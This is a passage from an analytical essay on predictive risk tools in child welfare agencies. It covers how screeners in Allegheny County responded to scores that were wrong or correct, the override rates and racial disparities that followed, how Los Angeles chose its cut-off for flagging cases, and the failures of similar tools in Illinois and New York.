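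Supervisors could override the default but had to document their reason. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), between December 2016 and November 2018 staff investigated 61% of the reports for which the software had preselected an investigation.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what scores reports from the 19 months before the launch would have received. Staff had screened in 58% of the reports that would have triggered the default. Because they already made the same decision as the rule most of the time, the 61% can't be read as a measure of the rule's influence, or the other 39% as healthy scepticism.

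After the launch, staff screened in 71% of the reports whose correctly calculated scores met the rule, while the overall rate stayed around 45%. So the tool probably changed which families staff investigated. The 71% is higher than the county's 61% partly because it includes many reports for which the default should have appeared but didn't.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than two years the county's software calculated some scores wrongly, and screeners didn't know. Live database queries returned zero for counts and yes-or-no items that should have been higher, so the tool could treat a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, date the repair to February 2019, so the fault was present throughout the period behind the 61% figure.

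This was a natural experiment, an accident that sorts cases roughly as a trial would. No agency could ethically show screeners wrong scores on purpose, but here the researchers could recalculate the score each report should have had and compare it with the one shown on the screen.

The same three researchers give the fullest counts in a reanalysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). The displayed score was too low for 5,836 of the 10,946 reports between August 2016 and December 2017, correct for 2,458 and too high for 2,652. Most errors were small, but even a small error can change the result when a rule has a sharp cut-off. The default should have appeared on 2,849 reports but appeared on only 891 of them, and it appeared on 41 others by mistake.

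De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, staff sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The investigations seemed to support these decisions. Caseworkers accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, and the county says that its investigators never saw the score.

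Staff also seemed a little less willing to accept the default when it was a mistake. They screened in 66% of all the reports that displayed it and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. This evidence is much weaker, because the nine-point difference comes to roughly four reports if the first analysis had about as many mistaken defaults as the reanalysis.

The result for low scores is more solid, but it is easy to overstate. The fault replaced recorded information with zeros, so it could only affect families with something on record. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 13, but one has a modest history and the other has a long history that the software has partly dropped. A screener who reads both files in the usual way will worry more about the second family, even without suspecting that its score is wrong. So the experiment shows that staff used information other than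 the score, but not that they detected errors.

Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their figures illustrate it. They compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times those for a correctly displayed report. Among investigated families, the odds that the agency opened or reopened a case were about 2.8 times as high when the displayed score had been too low. Displaying too low a score can't make a family riskier, so the families affected by the fault must have differed in ways that even the correct score missed.

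Reading the file independently protects against a bad score, so for a child's safety it may not matter whether the screener also noticed the fault. That protection is lost if staff start treating the score as a summary and stop reading the file.

Researchers divide automation bias, or excessive deference to software, into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the software gave no warning, and errors of commission, where people act because the software wrongly recommended it. The Allegheny results are reassuring about omission because staff screened in the reports that should have triggered the default at much the same rate whether or not the default appeared.

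The findings are less reassuring about errors of commission, in which staff follow a mistaken default. For the 41 reports with a mistaken default, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times those for comparable reports, and the families whom staff then investigated were less likely to need services. Fogliato and colleagues treat this only as a hint, since neither result met their standard of statistical significance. But one would expect this pattern from a rule that lets staff follow the default without approval and requires a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

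The fault also helps explain why published override rates disagree. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors screened out 21% of the children covered by the default, far below the 39% implied by the county's figure. The paper counts children instead of reports. It also uses corrected scores, so its 79% "agreement" includes many decisions by people who never saw the default.

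### Whether experience makes a difference

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the good results. Screeners could still open the underlying records, where the history was correct, and many had learned the job before the tool arrived. But staff turnover in the field is high, and newer screeners who have never worked without a score might not know how to manage without one.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested part of this with 28,736 discretionary reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed 11 of the county's 76 screeners as senior, meaning those who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the launch. Another 16 were junior, with at least 300 reports but no experience from before the tool. The remaining 49, mostly temporary staff, handled a quarter of the reports. All three groups received reports with similar scores.

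At every score, senior screeners' reports led to an investigation more often than junior screeners' reports did. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score a little more closely. After adjustment for the allegations, the people on the report, the month and the supervisor, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones, so the gap between the groups narrowed from about ten points at a score of 1 to about four at a score of 20.

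This could mean that newer staff rely on the score more, but the researchers couldn't rule out that supervisors give experienced staff the reports that sound worse. Following the score more closely also doesn't necessarily mean relying on it badly. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of what was happening to the children, so they studied patterns of decisions and made no claim about their quality.

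The fault allowed a more direct comparison. Where the default did not appear, an investigation was more likely when the displayed score was too low than when a correct score of the same size was displayed. The difference was about 14 percentage points for senior screeners and temporary staff, and 15 for junior screeners. People who had never worked without the tool compensated as much as those who had.

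This finding is encouraging, but the junior screeners worked beside senior colleagues, and supervisors made the final decisions. It therefore provides little evidence about offices where nobody remembers working without a score.

Screeners as a group compensated far more for scores that were too low (by about 12 points) than for scores that were too high (by about four). This imbalance may be sensible if missing a child at risk is the worse mistake. It would also appear if people noticed alarming information in a file more easily than its absence.

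The county hoped the tool would make screening more consistent as well as more accurate. Its evaluation found no sign of greater consistency among the 11 screeners who handled many reports both before and after the launch, but with so few screeners it could have detected only a very large change.

### Overrides and the gap between Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues (led by a different Cheng) studied how workers' disagreements with the score affected racial disparities. They compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical automatic rule that would investigate every child whose report scored 15 or more, and no others. The agency's leaders say they do not leave decisions entirely to the tool.

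In the original analysis, the rule would have screened in 71.0% of Black children and 50.9% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the score screened in 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of nine points. Narrowing the gap seemed to reduce accuracy, which was 51.0% for the rule's decisions and 46.5% for the staff's.

On 19 April 2022, days before the paper's presentation at a conference, county employees objected to the researchers' data. They said that they used a different dataset for their own analysis and that the variable identifying each child contained errors. They also recommended a different way to exclude families with open cases, for whom the score could have made no difference. They sent new data on 27 April, and two days later the researchers published the results of a complete rerun in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton,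 Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| | Original analysis | County's corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Records (one per child per report) | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Score-only rule: Black and white children screened in | 71.0% and 50.9% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Gap under the rule | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the score: Black and white children screened in | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Gap for staff with the score | 9 points | 7.1 points |
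| Staff before the tool: Black and white children screened in | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
| Gap for staff before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy of the rule | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of staff with the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding held in the corrected data, but staff were two points more accurate than the rule, not less. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which is better. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, uses only the corrected figures.

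The accuracy measure was weak. It counts a decision to investigate as right if the child entered care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as right if neither happened. A coin toss would score 50% on this measure, about the same as the staff and the rule. An investigation that led to useful help but no placement would normally count as a mistake.

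The measure also relies on what happened after real decisions to evaluate a hypothetical rule. If staff closed a report that the rule would have sent for investigation, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to a placement. Staff were also looking for immediate dangers, not trying to predict placement.

The gap of 7.1 points is close to the 7.8 points from before the tool existed, so the corrected data mostly show that staff carried on much as before and did not adopt the score's larger disparity. Following the rule would also have meant investigating more families overall, about 59% of Black and white children compared with 47% under staff decisions. These rates had been close in the original data, which was one of the reasons for setting the cut-off at 15.

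Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their own score-only rule the same overall screening rate as the staff. The rule would have investigated 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of other reports. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, and before the tool they investigated 68% and 59%. So the rule produces a larger disparity than the staff do, even when it investigates no more families.

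In the original data, staff screened out about 31% of the Black children whom the rule would have investigated, and about 35% of the white children. This suggests that staff were not correcting the score in favour of Black families. Staff screened out a larger share of all Black children against the rule's recommendation (22.3%, compared with 17.6% of all white children) because the rule had picked out a much larger share of Black children.

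In the other direction, staff went against the rule to screen in 13.1% of all Black children and 19.5% of all white children. (The paper's text gives 29.5% for white children, but its totals imply 19.5%.) Among only the children whom the rule would have screened out, staff screened in roughly 45% of Black children and 40% of white children. At both ends of the scale, staff were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a white child.

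The gap still narrowed, because basing decisions partly on anything other than the score weakens the score's effect. If staff override a share *r* of recommendations at random in both groups, the gap shrinks to (1 − 2*r*) times its original size. Staff overrode about 36% of recommendations, so random overriding would have cut the 20-point gap to about six points, compared with the actual nine.

Neither a narrower gap nor a high agreement rate is therefore proof of good judgement. A narrower gap may still be desirable. If the score is high for some Black families partly because of past unfair treatment, following it less closely spares some of them a needless investigation. But the same overrides could also leave some children in danger, and these figures don't distinguish between the two outcomes.

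Most staff in the study didn't think they were reducing disparities on purpose. One supervisor called the reduction "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers said they allowed for bias in who gets reported, for example when a caller seemed to object to a family's manners rather than to any harm to the child.

Cheng and Chouldechova reach a compatible result in a different way. After the repair, staff screened in reports about Black children 5.5 percentage points more often than reports about white children with the same score. When Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the allegations and other details of the report, the difference fell to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that screeners were responding to the contents of reports and not directly to race. However, the analysis can't show whether callers had described similar families in similar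 ways.

The Allegheny studies are a good reason for agencies to be cautious about full automation. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams using a score in Colorado did better than a mandatory rule would have.

### When a tool crowds out judgement

Conditions in Allegheny County favoured independent judgement. The software calculated the score with no effort from the screener, the records stayed open, and a supervisor read every report. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Devansh Saxena and colleagues describe less favourable conditions at an agency they studied for two years. Caseworkers there relied heavily on algorithmic tools and had to gather information about families for them. Their decisions became less consistent and less reliable, and they had to do extra work to repair the damage.

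This study looked closely at one agency and did not compare it with a similar office that had no tools. It can describe how decisions went wrong, but not how much better they would have been without the tools. The tools also required more of caseworkers than the Allegheny score does, so the results do not directly contradict the Allegheny findings.

They do suggest why the Allegheny findings might not carry over. To override a tool well, a worker needs a view of the family that doesn't come from the tool. A caseworker who spends most of a visit collecting answers for a form may never develop one. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also points to research on the harm agencies can do through excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and on how these patterns enter tools such as Allegheny's. Overriding one score at the hotline doesn't remove these patterns from the data.

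### Telling a sound override from a habitual one

A sound override usually rests on a fact that someone else could check. Cheng and colleagues watched an Allegheny caseworker handle a report that a judge had ordered after a juvenile court hearing. The family had many earlier reports and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody. However serious the family's history, the child's custody bears directly on whether an investigation would achieve anything, and the model could not take it into account.

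A common complaint among the same staff is that the tool gives high scores to families on public benefits. This is only partly true, and a screener could say it about a great many families. According to the county, for 45% of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits had. One supervisor pointed out that other records common among poor families might still raise their scores. That may well be right, but it is a criticism of the model, not a reason to think that a particular family is safer than its score suggests. When a screener's reason would fit most families with the same score, it suggests that the screener is departing from the score out of habit.

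It also matters whether a worker is overriding a low score or a high one. In another case the software recommended screening out a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The caseworker planned to override it because the allegation was serious and an earlier report had made a similar one. A worker who overrides low scores for reasons like these, but high scores only on firmer evidence, is allowing for the different harms of wrongly screening a report out and wrongly screening one in. Closing high-scoring reports because the details are vague means overriding high scores on weak evidence, when missing details are a reason to find out more.

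If staff are good at judging when to set aside a high score, the families they do this for should, over many cases, come to harm less often than other families with the same scores. If they don't, staff did no better than choosing families at random.

Douglas County's figures from before it launched its tool roughly illustrate such a check. Among children who would have scored 20, 27% of those whom staff screened out later entered care, compared with a predicted 35% for all children with that score. At best, staff were picking out somewhat safer families, and even that is uncertain because a child whom nobody visits is less likely to enter care, whatever is happening at home.

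## Choosing how many cases to flag and who sees the flag

A call screener can treat a score of 14 differently from a score of 19, but a complexity flag is either present or absent, so the agency must decide in advance what score triggers one. With a low cut-off, supervisors give extra attention to more of the children who will later enter care or come to harm, but also to many who won't. Raising the cut-off reduces these false alarms but increases the number of missed cases.

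### One thousand children in Los Angeles

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues justify flagging a tenth of investigations in Los Angeles by supervisors' workload and attention.

Leaving aside the age rule, that means about 100 flags for every 1,000 children in the county's test data. About 57 of the flagged children enter care within two years and 43 do not. Another 81 children enter care without being flagged.

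The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The developers' main report gives the placement rate among unflagged children as 8% in its overview and 9% in its methods section, and Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues repeat the 8% in their July 2026 addendum. At 8%, 72 unflagged children would enter care, and the top tenth would account for 44% of all placements. The county reports 40.8%, which implies a rate of about 9%.

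Even a perfect model would have missed 38 of the 81 cases, because it had only 100 flags for 138 placements. The other 43 were missed because 43 flags went to children who did not enter care. A better model could reduce that number, but missing fewer than 38 cases would require a lower cut-off, so that more children are flagged.

Lowering the cut-off brings diminishing returns, because the next children in the ranking are less likely to enter care than those already flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of the next 100 children enter care. Flagging them too would cut missed cases from 81 to 56 but raise false alarms from 43 to 118, which is three more false alarms for each additional child correctly flagged.

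Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the flag leads to. A false alarm in Los Angeles takes up a supervisor's time and may bring the family more contact with the agency. Suppose the benefit of closer supervision were ten times its burden for a child who would otherwise enter care, and zero for other children. The agency should then flag every child whose chance of entering care is above 10%. An agency can't set a cut-off this way without knowing how much good the supervision does.

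The benefit probably also varies among children who enter care. About a third of the placements in the Los Angeles data resulted from the current investigation, which left little opportunity to prevent them. If that share holds among the 57 flagged children, about 38 entered care only after a later report, and closer supervision has the best chance of preventing those removals.

A single cut-off also produces different numbers of mistakes in different groups. The county's published rates imply these results:

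| Per 1,000 investigated children | All | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter care within two years | 138 | 197 | 133 | 129 |
| Flagged | 100 | 164 | 88 | 101 |
| Flagged but do not enter care | 43 | 69 | 39 | 47 |
| Enter care without a flag | 81 | 102 | 84 | 75 |

The developers found in their fairness check that a flag is about equally accurate in each group. But Black children enter care more often, so the same cut-off produces both more false alarms and more missed cases among them. The false alarms matter less if a flag brings useful help than if it mainly brings more scrutiny.

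### Predicting deaths and serious injuries

Foster care placement is common enough among investigated children for a flag to predict it correctly more than half the time. Deaths and severe injuries, which agencies most want to prevent, are far rarer. The Los Angeles developers looked at 19 children who were killed in homicides between 2016 and 2020 after an earlier investigation. Ten would have been flagged at some point before their deaths, compared with 9.9% of the children who did not die. The flag therefore picks out children in greater danger, but it would have missed nine of the victims, and almost all the children it flagged survived.

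The county had earlier tried to predict such tragedies directly. *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (Nash, 2017), a report to the county's governing board, describes Project AURA, a pilot the county completed with the software company SAS in October 2014. The tool correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk, but it also gave high scores to 3,829 children who were not at risk of a tragic outcome. Only about 4% of the high scores were right, so staff would have had to look closely at about 23 children to find one in serious danger.

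Nash warned that so many false positives could overwhelm the agency. He also objected that SAS kept the model's workings secret, so nobody could tell how different factors affected a score. The county abandoned the project.

AURA could have ranked children well and still had a success rate of 4%. For example, if 50 out of 10,000 children will suffer a tragic outcome, a model that flags 40 of them and only 9% of the other children will still raise 896 false alarms, and only 4% of its flags will be right. It would therefore be unfair to compare AURA's 4% directly with the 57% for the current Los Angeles flag, which predicts a much more common event. But the workload would be just as heavy even if AURA ranked children well.

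### What went wrong in Illinois

Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, a programme from the non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology. The programme scored children reported to the hotline from 1 to 100, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes the newspaper's findings from the state's internal data. The programme gave more than 4,100 children a 90% or greater probability of death or serious injury within two years, and gave 369 children, all under nine, a probability of 100%.

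Taken literally, these figures meant that at least 3,690 of the 4,100 would be killed or seriously injured. Eckerd Connects replied that a score only showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and said it had corrected confusing wording on the state's portal. A family can closely resemble those past cases and still have a small chance of the same outcome if many similar families never come to such harm.

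Eckerd also pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years. Los Angeles flags a much larger share, a tenth. A dedicated team might have coped with 4,100 over two years, which is about 170 a month across the state. Eckerd said it recommended the scores for experienced staff trained on the model, not for frontline caseworkers. In practice, the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

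The people who received these warnings did not always have the means to act on them. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes private agencies whose contracts required them to accept every family the state referred for in-home services. Some of the children had been rated as having a 99% probability of death or serious injury, but the state offered no additional funding. The inspector general argued that, whatever the statistical merit of such ratings, the state should have responded by asking whether the child needed a court's protection or more services.

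The programme also missed children in danger. Seventeen-month-old Semaj Crosby did not have a high score, although the state had carried out at least ten abuse investigations before her death in April 2017. Child Welfare Monitor's *Inspector General*, a summary of the inspector general's findings, says that her region at times had only 66% of the staff it needed.

A lower cut-off doesn't help when a child's record is incomplete. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the Tribune had found many data-entry errors in two of the missed cases. The programme also failed to link investigations of many children to investigations of their siblings or other adults in the home. The department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the programme in December 2017, saying it "didn't seem to be predicting much".

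### A statewide evaluation of Rapid Safety Feedback

Illinois had poor data, confusing labels and staff shortages, so it was not a fair test of the basic idea, which was to have specialists review high-risk investigations while there was still time to improve them. Eckerd, the developer, was already promoting the idea widely. Lindert (2016), testifying to Congress on Eckerd's behalf, reported that critical case practices had improved by an average of 22%. Eckerd was then preparing to introduce the programme in five states and working with Casey Family Programs, a foundation, on an independent evaluation.

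*Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), a later study in *Child Abuse & Neglect*, tested whether the programme protected children across one state. Reviewers assessed key parts of an investigation while it was under way and coached staff where necessary. The researchers compared high-risk children whose investigations were reviewed in this way with others who received the usual service. They looked for severe physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect within 12 months of the agency's previous investigation.

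The programme did not reduce severe maltreatment. The estimated odds were slightly higher with the programme (odds ratio 1.05). If 10% of children would have suffered severe maltreatment without it, this ratio implies about 10.4% would with it.

The study was quasi-experimental, so children were not randomly assigned to the review. If the reviewed children were in more danger in ways the data didn't record, the comparison could have hidden a modest benefit. The researchers suggest that maltreatment up to a year later may be too distant an outcome for a process meant to improve an investigation and its safety plan. They may be right, and the 22% improvement in practice could then be real. But the programme selected these children because of their risk of severe harm, so an agency would want it to reduce that harm.

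The null result applies to the whole package of model, review and coaching, so it doesn't show which part failed or whether a different cut-off would have worked better. Los Angeles reports better results from its pilot, which relies on a family's usual supervisor instead of outside reviewers.

### New York City's review list

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) sets its cut-off by how many cases its staff can review. According to the city's *LL35* (2024), the annual list of algorithmic tools that city agencies must publish, a quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year. ACS built a model to help select them and first used it in May 2018, according to *LL35* (2025). On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within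 the next 24 months. The highest score among the children determines the investigation's rank.

ACS now has six such models, according to Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, including one that helps it choose families for just 100 housing vouchers.

Weiner and Chor (2019), in *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services*, give error rates for an early version of the severe-harm model. About 5.7% of children had the outcome. With a cut-off at roughly the top 15% of scores, the model flagged half of these children and 12% of the others. For every 1,000 children, there were about 28 correct flags, 113 false alarms and 28 missed cases, so about one flag in five was correct.

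The review unit now covers about 6% of investigations. A stricter cut-off should make a larger share of the flags correct, but it leaves more children unflagged. In an internal audit that The Markup obtained for *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), ACS acknowledges that the predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct".

The unit has to choose its 3,000 investigations somehow, so that objection is weaker than it sounds. The audit found that the model was better at identifying past cases that ended in harm than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. Critics have a stronger objection to the information the model uses. Its 279 variables include the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood, and the audit accepts that geography may partly stand in for race. The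 2019 version also included the child's race. Los Angeles leaves out both race and geography.

After a flag, a senior specialist may meet the investigators and tell them to take further steps, such as interviewing relatives or consulting clinical experts. ACS has not studied how these reviews affect case outcomes, and its spokesperson told the Markup that designing an experiment to do so was not feasible. But because the number of reviews is limited, researchers could compare investigations just above the cut-off with those just below it, without denying anyone a review. The two groups should be very similar apart from the review. Detecting an effect on severe harm might take several years of cases, though 3,000 reviews a year is a useful number.

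### Supervisor, caseworker or neither

Nash recommended that an agency decide who will receive a prediction, and how they will use it, before it adopts a model. Agencies have made different choices. In Los Angeles, the supervisor, the caseworker and the managers involved in an investigation can all see the flag. ACS does not tell its caseworkers when the model has flagged a case, and Allegheny County says its investigators don't see the score from the hotline.

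Agencies have good reason to show the flag only to supervisors, because it is meant to help them divide their time among many investigations. A caseworker who knows that a model has flagged a family may see an untidy kitchen or a hostile parent as confirmation. The danger is greater when the model predicts placement, which caseworkers help to decide. If a flag makes them more likely to seek removal, it helps make the prediction come true, and the next version of the model is trained on the result.

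The flag may be hard to keep secret, however. A caseworker whose supervisor asks for extra meetings about one family will probably guess why. A caseworker who isn't told about the flag also can't correct the supervisor's view of the family, for example by pointing out that the score reflects a relative who has moved away.

Los Angeles shows the flag to both supervisors and caseworkers because it wants them to act on it together, ideally by reviewing the family's full record before the first visit. They already review the county's risk checklist results together. Staff see the words "Enhanced Support", which the developers chose to avoid attaching a harmful label to a family. They don't see a probability, and other investigations receive no score.

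This avoids the false precision of the Illinois percentages, but staff can still take a missing flag as reassurance. More than half of the Los Angeles children who enter care come from unflagged investigations, so a caseworker who did this could overlook many of them. Showing flags to caseworkers may also make them defensive, since leaving a flagged child at home could look reckless if something later goes wrong.

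An agency that wants to check its staff's work can show the flag only to a separate reviewer, not to the caseworker or supervisor. The reviewer uses it to choose cases, then judges each investigation independently. But the reviewer has to go through the caseworker to change anything, as in New York, where the caseworker may receive new instructions without learning how the agency chose the case. Neither New York nor the 2022 evaluation compared these arrangements, so neither shows which protects children best.

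The flag's purpose seems the best guide to who should see it. If the agency wants the caseworker to do something differently, the caseworker should know about the flag. If it wants an independent check on the caseworker's judgement, it has a reason to withhold the flag, at least until the reviewer has reached a view.

A visible warning is still of little use if nobody has to respond to it. Nash wrote his report after Yonatan, an 11-year-old boy, died in August 2016. The county's checklist had rated Yonatan's family as high risk in all four investigations during his life. Nash also examined the records of children who later died, nearly died or suffered another critical incident. Where the checklist had shown a high or very high risk but staff had not substantiated the allegation, the county opened a case for five children and did not open one for 162. County policy generally prevented staff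 from opening a case without a substantiated allegation, so a caseworker could see the warning and have no clear way to act on it.

### Whether to tell the family

ACS does not tell families or their lawyers about a flag either. A lawyer at Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that the evidence her organisation receives in individual cases contains no sign of such tools. According to a strongly critical article in Defector, ACS argues that public oversight is unnecessary because the models only prioritise cases for staff to review. Staff do make the decisions, but a review can lead to home visits and calls to a child's teachers.

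Telling a family about a flag could frighten parents over a prediction that is probably wrong, and make them less willing to talk to the caseworker. But parents know their own history, which the agency may have recorded incorrectly. The New York Civil Liberties Union supports a state bill, the Digital Fairness Act, that would require agencies to tell people when an automated decision-making tool is used on them and let them contest the decision. The errors in Illinois are a practical reason for such a right, since a parent could have told the agency that it had entered something wrongly or failed to connect two children in the same home.

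## Whether a complexity flag changes how supervisors think and work

The fullest evidence of what supervisors do with a complexity flag comes from Los Angeles County, where three regional offices began using one in August 2021. The county's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) had struggled with supervision for years. According to Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, a county commission found in 2014 that the least experienced workers often handled complicated emergencies. In 2019, state auditors found that staff still had trouble completing safety and risk assessments accurately or on time. DCFS hoped a flag would help supervisors catch such lapses early.

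### What supervisors in the pilot offices received

The model runs overnight and flags new investigations that score in the top tenth for risk and involve a child aged ten or younger. DCFS added the age rule because 90% of children who die from maltreatment are in that age group. Supervisors see the flag the next morning, which is late for the one in five investigations that need an immediate response. During the pilot, the flag also wasn't updated after an investigation began, so a worrying discovery on day five could not trigger a flag.

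The flag appears on "Open Referrals by Days Open", a list of current investigations that supervisors already consulted often. Supervisors also received a new "Investigation Overview Report", which summarises a family's child protection history and highlights 16 kinds of information that matter for an investigation or services. The developers chose these 16 after watching supervisors search the case system. The report covers every open investigation in the pilot offices, whether flagged or not.

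Before the launch, supervisors could attend voluntary training sessions on the model, the two reports and nine suggested practices. One suggestion was to consult the assistant regional administrator (the next manager up) at the start of an investigation instead of the end. Others included bringing in community agencies early and assigning a parent who had been through the system to support the family. DCFS made none of these practices compulsory and let each office choose, so supervisors could respond to the same flag very differently or not at all.

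### Complexity inferred from risk

The model predicts foster care placement, and nobody measured how complex the investigations were. The developers inferred complexity from risk because they reasoned that children likely to enter care tend to come from families with long histories and needs that earlier services didn't meet.

That is often true, but risk and complexity can differ. If a baby has a broken arm and doctors disagree about the cause, the investigation would be very hard, yet the model might well not flag the case if the parents have no record. The model might flag another family because of years of neglect reports, even though the newest report repeats what the caseworker already knows.

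Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022), a review of the first 11 months, compares flagged investigations with the others in the pilot offices:

| Share of investigations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Family already had an open case | 42% | 9% |
| Five or more earlier confirmed allegations of general neglect | 31% | 5% |
| Four or more children | 27% | 13% |
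| Needed an immediate response | 26% | 18% |
| Current allegation of general neglect | 78% | 49% |
| Current allegation of physical abuse | 22% | 33% |
| Current allegation of sexual abuse | 5% | 11% |

DCFS presents differences like these as a sign that the model finds families with distinct needs, but the long histories are weak evidence of this because the model selected families largely on their histories. The current allegations are more informative, since flagged investigations were less likely than others to involve physical or sexual abuse and much more likely to involve neglect. So the flag mostly identifies families with a long record of neglect, which is only one way an investigation can be complex.

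One flagged investigation concerned a five-year-old girl whose caretaker was allegedly unable to look after her. The agency had twice confirmed neglect and had already provided services at home. An adult named in the new report had a record of confirmed physical abuse. A supervisor would have good reason to ask why the earlier help hadn't lasted, which a caseworker can easily miss while busy establishing what happened this week.

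In 42% of flagged investigations, the family already had an open case, so another caseworker probably knew the history well. The flag's main use in these investigations may be to get the investigator and that caseworker to talk. DCFS later said the tool had improved communication between investigators and the staff who work with families over the longer term.

### The first three months

DCFS engaged the research company Mathematica to monitor the launch. *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring* (Kalisher and Abendroth, 2022) describes how Mathematica gathered feedback. It surveyed supervisors of emergency investigations in early September 2021. In September and October it held a focus group with supervisors in each office, along with a second short survey, and in November it held a focus group with caseworkers. It also joined regular meetings with the offices' managers. Mathematica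 had been involved since the pilot began, so it was not an outside evaluator. Its aim was to advise DCFS on whether and how to expand the pilot.

Between August and October, the model flagged 151 investigations involving 408 children, or 7.7% of all investigations in the three offices. Supervisors had an average of one flagged investigation at a time in Belvedere, 1.5 in Santa Fe Springs and two in Lancaster. The most any supervisor had at once was seven. The offices' workloads differed partly because the families they investigated differed. Over the first 11 months, nearly 13% of the children investigated in Lancaster were in flagged investigations, compared with less than 6% in Santa Fe Springs.

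Most supervisors found the new reports helpful, mainly because they put a family's history in one place, while staff normally had to search several systems for it. Some thought they would have found the same information anyway during the investigation. Both views can be right, since the benefit may be finding it sooner. One supervisor explained the approach as "Let's not wait until day 20, let's get in there at day 10."

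Two of the three offices reported changes in practice. One adopted a protocol for flagged investigations, and its supervisors reported earlier and more frequent consultations. In another, administrators sent more reminders and monitored more closely. The third reported no change, and a caseworker there explained that colleagues already discussed cases together routinely.

Where practice did change, supervisors said they met more often and thought differently about families. They said they looked more closely at flagged reports and concentrated on recurring problems. Some said that group discussions raised points they hadn't considered. Others had feared that the flag would make staff quicker to intervene, but this worry faded, and one supervisor guessed that it had had the opposite effect.

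All of this evidence comes from staff describing their own work. Nobody observed supervisors discussing flagged and unflagged families, as researchers in Colorado did with screening teams. A Los Angeles supervisor who remembers calling an early meeting because of a flag might have called it anyway because of the family's long history.

The extra attention also added to workloads. Caseworkers said that flagged investigations needed more time than they had, and some said their other families got less attention. Some managers attended six case meetings within two weeks. One staff member complained that managers were asking about a single flagged report twice a week, when it was only "one referral of a whole caseload". Caseworkers suggested a special unit of experienced staff for these investigations, or longer deadlines.

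Unflagged families could therefore lose supervision as flagged families gain it. Most children who enter care come from unflagged investigations, so this loss could offset a good part of the benefit. Kalisher and Abendroth recommended giving caseworkers more time for flagged investigations and replacing the menu of practices with a clear protocol.

### Whether attitudes changed

Supervisors rated their feelings about the pilot from 0 to 10. Those who were handling flagged investigations, or whose offices consulted more about them, were more positive, but the surveys can't establish that using the flag caused this.

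The samples were tiny. The published percentages are consistent with a total of either 30 or 35 responses across the two surveys, and only 13 or 14 on some questions. Some supervisors may have answered both surveys. If, for example, 12 of 17 supervisors with flagged investigations liked the pilot (71%), compared with 5 of 12 without (42%), the 95% margin of error on that 29-point difference would be about 35 points either way.

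The first survey also went out a month after the launch, so there is no baseline for what these supervisors thought before it. They answered that survey online and the second during focus groups, where people may be more polite about a project their managers support. Mathematica did not survey supervisors in other offices, so any change over time could have had causes unrelated to the flag.

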